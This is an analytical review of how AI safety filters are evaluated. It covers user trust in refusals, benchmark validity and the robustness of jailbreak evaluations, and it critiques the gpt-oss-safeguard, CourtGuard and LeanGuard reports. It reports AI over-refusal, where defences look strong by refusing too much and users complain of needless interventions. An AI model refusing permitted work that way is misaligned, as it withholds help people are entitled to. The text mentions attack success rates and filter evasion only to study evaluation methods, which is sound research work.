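There are good reasons to expect refusals to reduce trust. People trust systems partly for their competence, and a refusal looks like a failure to do the job. A refusal on ethical grounds can also feel like an accusation. The evidence that people dislike refusals is strong because different methods produced the same result. Participants in two experiments rated refusals lower than any other reply, voters on Chatbot Arena preferred almost any other reply to a refusal, and some users of Claude Fable 5 complained about needless interventions.

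The evidence that users who dislike a refusal also come to distrust the system is much weaker. Nahar and colleagues tested whether refusals lowered users' opinion of the whole system and found no drop on average, even when more than a fifth of the replies were refusals. *Know What Not To Know* found no loss of perceived trustworthiness either. Both studies concern systems that withheld answers because of uncertainty, and people may judge a system more harshly when it refuses for moral reasons. Pasch's votes are consistent with that, but they measure preference for one reply over another rather than trust in the system.

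The opposite view is that visible protection earns trust because it shows that somebody has taken care. Pasch also considers this possibility, since people may see a refusal as a legitimate safeguard. Users would have to notice the protection, think it justified, and conclude that the rest of the system deserves more confidence. The smaller penalty for refusing flagged prompts supports the idea that users see such refusals as justified. Nahar and colleagues tested whether people would then trust the rest of the system more, in a setting where that trust would have been misplaced, and found that they didn't.

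Visible warnings are a related way of showing care, and the evidence for them is no better. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment with 508 people in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about its uncertain training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flatters its users. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its effect on them, so a company that measured only perceptions might have counted the labels as a success.

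On this evidence, a block is likely to annoy the person who receives it, but there is little basis for a company to claim that its filter raises trust or for critics to claim that an occasional block lowers trust in the whole system. The effect on trust probably depends on how often blocks occur, whether they seem justified and what the message says.

An operator could start by testing the message users see when a reply is blocked. This avoids the ethical problems of switching a filter off, because the unsafe reply stays blocked in every version. The operator can randomly assign users to see a bare notice, a short reason or an offer of related help, then compare how often they rephrase the request, whether they return, and how they answer a short trust scale. People should also label a sample of the blocked replies, so that the operator can report the results separately for correct and mistaken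 blocks. A message that helps users accept correct blocks might also make them less likely to object to mistaken ones, and the operator would then lose some of the complaints that reveal its filter's errors.

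## How published filter papers fall short

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Papers that introduce filters usually borrow these benchmarks, so they inherit some of the weaknesses, but they may still report how uncertain their own results are.

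### What the benchmark review can say about filters

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these down with a keyword search and a language model, and 29 experts read what remained. About 22% of the final 445 papers never defined what they were measuring. Nearly half of the definitions in the others were contested, meaning the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 7% used only test items drawn at random from a defined set of tasks.

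These percentages are rough. Two reviewers each coded the same 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate, with an average kappa of 0.52. Practice may also have changed since 2024.

The review selected papers that introduce a benchmark, while a filter paper typically introduces a filter and tests it on existing sets, so the 16% is not an estimate for filter papers. Researchers trying to show that a new filter beats its rivals have more reason to run a significance test than researchers publishing a set of questions, though they may also have more reason to avoid one. The findings about definitions and sampling apply more directly, because when a test set defines harm vaguely, a filter's score on it is just as vague. The nearest count for safety testing comes from the review by Wan and colleagues, in which 23 of 76 red-teaming papers did not define harm.

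### Whether safety scores agree with one another

If two benchmarks measure the same thing, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Scores on either should correlate less with scores on benchmarks that measure something else. Social scientists call these properties convergent and discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety.

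The researchers first grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They then ranked the models on every benchmark and calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. They excluded eight benchmarks because these barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

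Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, consistently ranked models similarly. For refusal, bias and "safety detection" (telling safe text from unsafe), correlations between benchmarks of the same type were often close to zero or negative. Some safety benchmarks agreed more with tests of ability than with each other. The clearest example is the accuracy score on BBQ, a widely used bias test that asks about ambiguous social situations. Its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A model can get BBQ questions wrong because it is prejudiced or reasons badly.

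Agreement between benchmarks also depended on how they were scored, sometimes more than on their subject. Benchmarks that used a language model as judge tended to agree with each other regardless of subject. When Desai and colleagues separated these benchmarks from the rest, a shared scoring method predicted agreement between two benchmarks, but a shared concept did not.

Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement doesn't prove the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like safety may have several parts that vary independently. The 53 models were also general-purpose, and results for trained filters might agree more. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the best filter on one safety-detection set will be the best on another. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks did behave as intended. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless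 ones more often.

### Where noise and bias enter

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that first appeared in 2025, covers a typical safety test from the choice of prompts to the final verdict. Some of the problems it describes add noise, which a larger sample would reduce, while others add bias, which would remain at any sample size.

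| Step | Problem | Example | Does it affect tests of filters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | Common sets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use a fraction of them | With 75 successes in 150 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 58% | Yes |
| Running the attack | Small differences in code and settings change the result | One attack on one model succeeded 71% to 85% of the time with a system prompt and 47% without | Only if the test uses newly generated attacks |
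| Generating replies | Researchers often have the model pick the likeliest token every time, unlike most products | A model can look safe this way and still give harmful replies in use | Yes, if the base model writes new replies |
| Judging replies | Judges err more on some models and attacks than on others | Across 5.3 million replies, the success rates from two common judges differed by up to 25% for some attacks | Yes, because a filter changes which replies the judge sees |
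| Reporting | Papers on defences often leave out wrongly refused requests | A defence can look strong because it refuses too much | Yes |

The differences that came from how the attack was run are the most worrying, because each version was a reasonable attempt to run the same experiment. A researcher who copied a baseline's success rate from another paper could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of a filter.

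Beyer and colleagues studied attacks on models and defences against them, so not all of this applies to filters. Testing a filter on saved, labelled replies avoids the second and third problems. But a filter that reads a written policy has a similar problem, because its verdicts can change when the policy is reworded.

### Three filter reports

OpenAI, a university team and a single researcher published filter reports within nine months of each other. Three reports are too few to show how common a gap is, but a close reading shows how the gaps affect particular claims.

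- OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) claims that two models that read a written policy classify text better than several other OpenAI models.
- Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, describe a filter in which one model argues that a reply is harmful, another defends it, and a third gives the verdict. All three work from retrieved policy documents. The researchers claim the best performance on standard benchmarks, and easy adaptation to new policies.
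- Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, presents a small classifier called LeanGuard and claims that writing out reasoning before the verdict does not make a filter more accurate.

| | gpt-oss-safeguard | CourtGuard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen data | An internal set of unstated size, plus two public sets | 50 new attack replies, plus samples of public sets | Public test sets only |
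| Baselines at equal false positive rates | No | No | Yes, against one other filter |
| Validated labels | Not described | Three annotators for one set of attack replies | Existing labels, not rechecked |
| Intervals | None, though one gap is described as not significant | None in the main text | Spread over three training runs, not over test items |
| Effect of switching the filter on | Not tested, not claimed | Tested only indirectly, on saved attack replies | Not tested, not claimed |
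| Live data | None described for classification, no claim made | None in the main text | None, despite remarks about production use |
| User study | None, no trust claim | None in the main text, despite a claim about public trust | None, no claim about users' trust |

Several of the empty cells are not faults. OpenAI and Na make no claims about whether users will trust a product more, so they didn't need to ask users. A paper about how well a classifier labels text doesn't have to measure real-world harm either, as long as nobody later cites it as evidence about that harm.

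#### Test items

The most important figure in OpenAI's report is hard to interpret. On the internal set, the larger model's "multi-policy accuracy" was 46.3%, against 43.2% for GPT-5's reasoning model. Each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if every label matched the reference label. If errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each policy if there were ten, or about 86% if there were five. The report doesn't give the number of policies or the numbers of misses and false alarms.

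Eight of the report's ten tables don't concern filtering. They show how the models behave as chatbots, a use that OpenAI advises against and tested only because anyone can download the models. One table gives BBQ accuracy as evidence on fairness. Given the findings of Desai and colleagues, the improvement in accuracy may partly reflect better reasoning. BBQ accuracy also doesn't measure whether the filter wrongly blocks text about particular groups of people, which an operator would want to know.

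Suleymanov and colleagues averaged their results over eight sets, and on two of these a filter could score well by blocking everything. One consists of 50 replies to a successful attack, all of them unsafe. The other is a sample of 180 replies from BeaverTails. The main text doesn't give its composition, but the published scores imply that at least 90% of the replies were unsafe, assuming that the weaker filters did not flag safe replies more often than unsafe ones. Labelling every reply "unsafe" would therefore have been at least 90% accurate, compared with 80% for the best method they tested. The same rule also beat real models on R-Judge.

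The choice of test items and policy can greatly change a filter's score. OpenAI reports an F1 score of 79.9% for its smaller model on ToxicChat. Suleymanov and colleagues tested the same model on 270 items from ToxicChat and got 32%, a gap that someone who read only one of the two papers would have no reason to suspect. They built their test around replies, while ToxicChat's labels describe the user's message, so many of the verdicts counted as errors may have been correct judgments of harmless replies. Different policy wording could also have contributed to the gap.

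Na's headline score averages three tasks (spotting harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals), and only five of the 13 test sets are about harmful replies. Those five are the most relevant to anyone choosing an output filter. On one of them, which uses replies from HarmBench, LeanGuard scored 81.6% and the smaller of the two reasoning filters it was compared with scored 84.5%.

#### Thresholds

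To check CourtGuard on better labels, Suleymanov and colleagues had three people label replies to nine kinds of attack. The labelers agreed well (kappa = 0.786). Only one of CourtGuard's four versions clearly beat the other methods on F1, although the paper reports that CourtGuard "consistently outperforms" them. That version also blocked more safe replies than its closest rival. The last column below applies each filter's rates to traffic in which 0.5% of replies are unsafe.

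| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | F1 score | Precision at 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B, one round of debate | 95.7% | 10.9% | 90.4% | 4% |
| CourtGuard with Llama-3-70B, two rounds | 87.8% | 5.7% | 89.5% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 90.1% | 6.9% | 90.0% | 6% |

The version with the highest F1 would have the lowest precision in use. All three would probably beat these figures on ordinary replies, because the safe replies here came from attacks. Since the filters ran at different false positive rates, the results don't show which is better at telling safe from unsafe. The paper's "ROC AUC" values don't help with this comparison. ROC AUC normally covers all thresholds, but the published values equal the average of recall and the share of safe replies passed, so they describe only the same single setting as the other results.

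Na did compare filters at the same false positive rate. With thresholds set to block 1% of safe items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and a reasoning filter caught 10.1%. LeanGuard therefore missed more than half of the harmful items at a setting many operators would choose, which readers could not have inferred from its average F1 of about 83%. The 1% is a share of the safe items in the test, not of real traffic, so an operator might need a quite different setting.

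#### Error bars

CourtGuard's best version averaged 87% accuracy over the eight sets, and WildGuard, an older filter, averaged 86%. Each average has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the averages alone don't show that CourtGuard is more accurate. A paired test might still find a difference, and outsiders could run one because Suleymanov and colleagues released the filters' outputs. In the paper's text, they highlight the 10-point gap between CourtGuard and Llama Guard 4.

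As evidence for its claim about adaptability, the CourtGuard paper reports a test in which CourtGuard judged 100 edits using Wikipedia's rules on vandalism. CourtGuard was right on 90% and the underlying model alone on 86%, which the paper calls a significant improvement. If both percentages are counts out of the same 100 edits, McNemar's test can't give a p-value below 0.125, however the errors overlap. The experiment shows that CourtGuard can apply a new policy without retraining, but not that the debate helps.

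Na trained each model three times and reports how much the scores varied. This is more than the other two reports offer, but it measures variation between training runs, not variation from the choice of test items. On the same small Llama model, F1 was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. If the spread between runs was 0.4 points, the largest value consistent with the paper, reasoning could still add up to about 0.8 points. That gain would hardly justify roughly a hundred times as much computation, so Na's practical advice holds, even though the claim that reasoning has no benefit is a little too strong.

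Na also doubts that reasoning filters are more robust, partly because LeanGuard lost only about 2.5 points of F1 when 30% of its training labels were wrong. But that test compared LeanGuard only with a small model that doesn't reason either. Nobody trained a reasoning filter on the same wrong labels, so the result doesn't show which kind of filter is more robust.

### The draft NIST guidance

In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft guide to benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments by the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and covering how to define objectives and choose benchmarks, run the evaluation, and analyse and report the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes individual practices, including quantifying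 uncertainty, considering whether to release results for each test item, and qualifying claims.

The draft is a useful standard for judging the three reports, though it would be unfair to mark them down for ignoring it, since OpenAI's came out before it and CourtGuard's within weeks of it. All three fall short on uncertainty. The draft separates variation in a model's answers from variation in the choice of test items, and Na's error bars, which come from retraining, measure neither. The academic papers are more open than OpenAI's. Suleymanov and colleagues released code, data and outputs, and Na released code, data splits and models. OpenAI released its models, but outsiders can't check the internal test behind its main comparison. OpenAI does qualify its claims well, warning that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard.

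A filter paper could follow the whole draft and still have no evidence about what its filter does in a product. Automated benchmarks measure performance on fixed items, so they don't cover live traffic or users' trust. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on the draft, has the same limit. It recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, which would improve most filter papers, but it doesn't cover the testing of safeguards.

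### Claims of trust made without participants

Suleymanov and colleagues write that systems able to cite the rule a reply has broken "will be essential for compliance and public trust". In a summary of their results, they also credit CourtGuard's citations with eliminating the "black box" trust issue. The main text reports no study of whether CourtGuard increased anyone's trust. The closest evidence is a review by a legal expert, who agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning and verdicts in 31 of 33 privacy and copyright cases (93.9%). The expert saw each verdict before judging it, which makes agreement more likely, and one lawyer's agreement is evidence of accuracy, not of public trust.

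The remark about public trust is in the paper's impact statement, where researchers are expected to speculate, and nothing else in the paper depends on it. People may plausibly prefer a reason to a stock refusal, but a reason can increase trust even when that trust isn't justified. When Na had a reasoning filter regenerate its reasoning, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs, and signals inside the model pointed to the final verdict from early on. The written reasons may therefore have justified a decision the filter had already made. CourtGuard works differently, and its accuracy changed with the policies it was given, so its citations may well influence its verdicts more. Even then, only a study with users could show whether they trust the system more and whether they are right to.

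The large reviews don't report how often filter papers make such claims. Bean and colleagues looked at how benchmarks handle definitions, sampling and scoring. *EvalSafetyGap* sorted 373 studies into eight kinds of evidence, none of which is users' trust. Two people could count the claims without much difficulty. They would read a random sample of filter papers, mark every statement that users or the public will trust a system more, and note whether each paper had any participants. They would have to separate these statements from claims that a system is *trustworthy*.

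### Cost, confidentiality and page limits

Cost is the best reason researchers have for leaving things out. Beyer and colleagues describe a common automated attack that runs the model 256,000 times for every prompt, so a university team may be able to afford only a few dozen prompts. They also accept that a small sample is enough when the effect is large. If an attack succeeds on all 50 prompts tested, its true success rate is almost certainly above 90%.

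This is a fair defence of small attack tests, but it doesn't excuse most of the gaps in the table. Researchers can report confidence intervals and add a rule that always answers "unsafe" without any new runs. They can also match false positive rates without new runs if the filter produces a score. Testing a single-pass filter on 10,000 more safe replies takes 10,000 runs of a small model, a fraction of the work of attacking one prompt. CourtGuard needs about five generated texts per reply, so extra testing takes more computation for a design like that. A user study is expensive because it needs nearly 800 people to detect a small effect, but researchers who can't afford one can leave out the claim about trust.

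Beyer and colleagues point out that when each team saves effort by testing on its own small selection of prompts, the next team has to rerun all the baselines to make a fair comparison. They suggest that each dataset come with a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. For judges, they recommend checking at least 100 examples by hand. This takes about a day and would expose a bad judge, but 100 examples are too few to confirm a very good one, because a judge with no errors in 100 checks could still be wrong 3% of the time.

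Companies more often cite confidentiality. SIRF, for instance, withheld traffic volumes, thresholds and confidence intervals for compliance reasons. Keeping thresholds secret makes sense, since they could help people evade a system. The case for withholding intervals is weaker. An interval calculated from all traffic could reveal how much traffic there is, but a company can avoid this by labelling a random sample of, say, 5,000 replies and publishing the interval for that sample.

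Page limits explain very little of what these papers leave out, because conference papers can have appendices and a company's own report can be any length. OpenAI's report includes a table of general-knowledge scores in 14 languages but no false positive rate. Na's short, single-author paper reports both recall at a fixed false positive rate and the spread between training runs.

Flawed measurements matter to an operator choosing a filter this month, who has to rely on the figures in a few papers. Some researchers would reply that the flaws don't matter much, because machine learning has advanced for years despite them. Beyer and colleagues take this argument seriously and cite image generation, which improved quickly while people criticised its standard metrics. A field can progress this way because many teams try many ideas and the ones that work tend to survive, but the operator can't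 wait for that process. Beyer and colleagues want reviewers to reject papers that ignore good practice. This would help with conference papers, but not with company reports and product pages, which don't need a reviewer's approval before publication.
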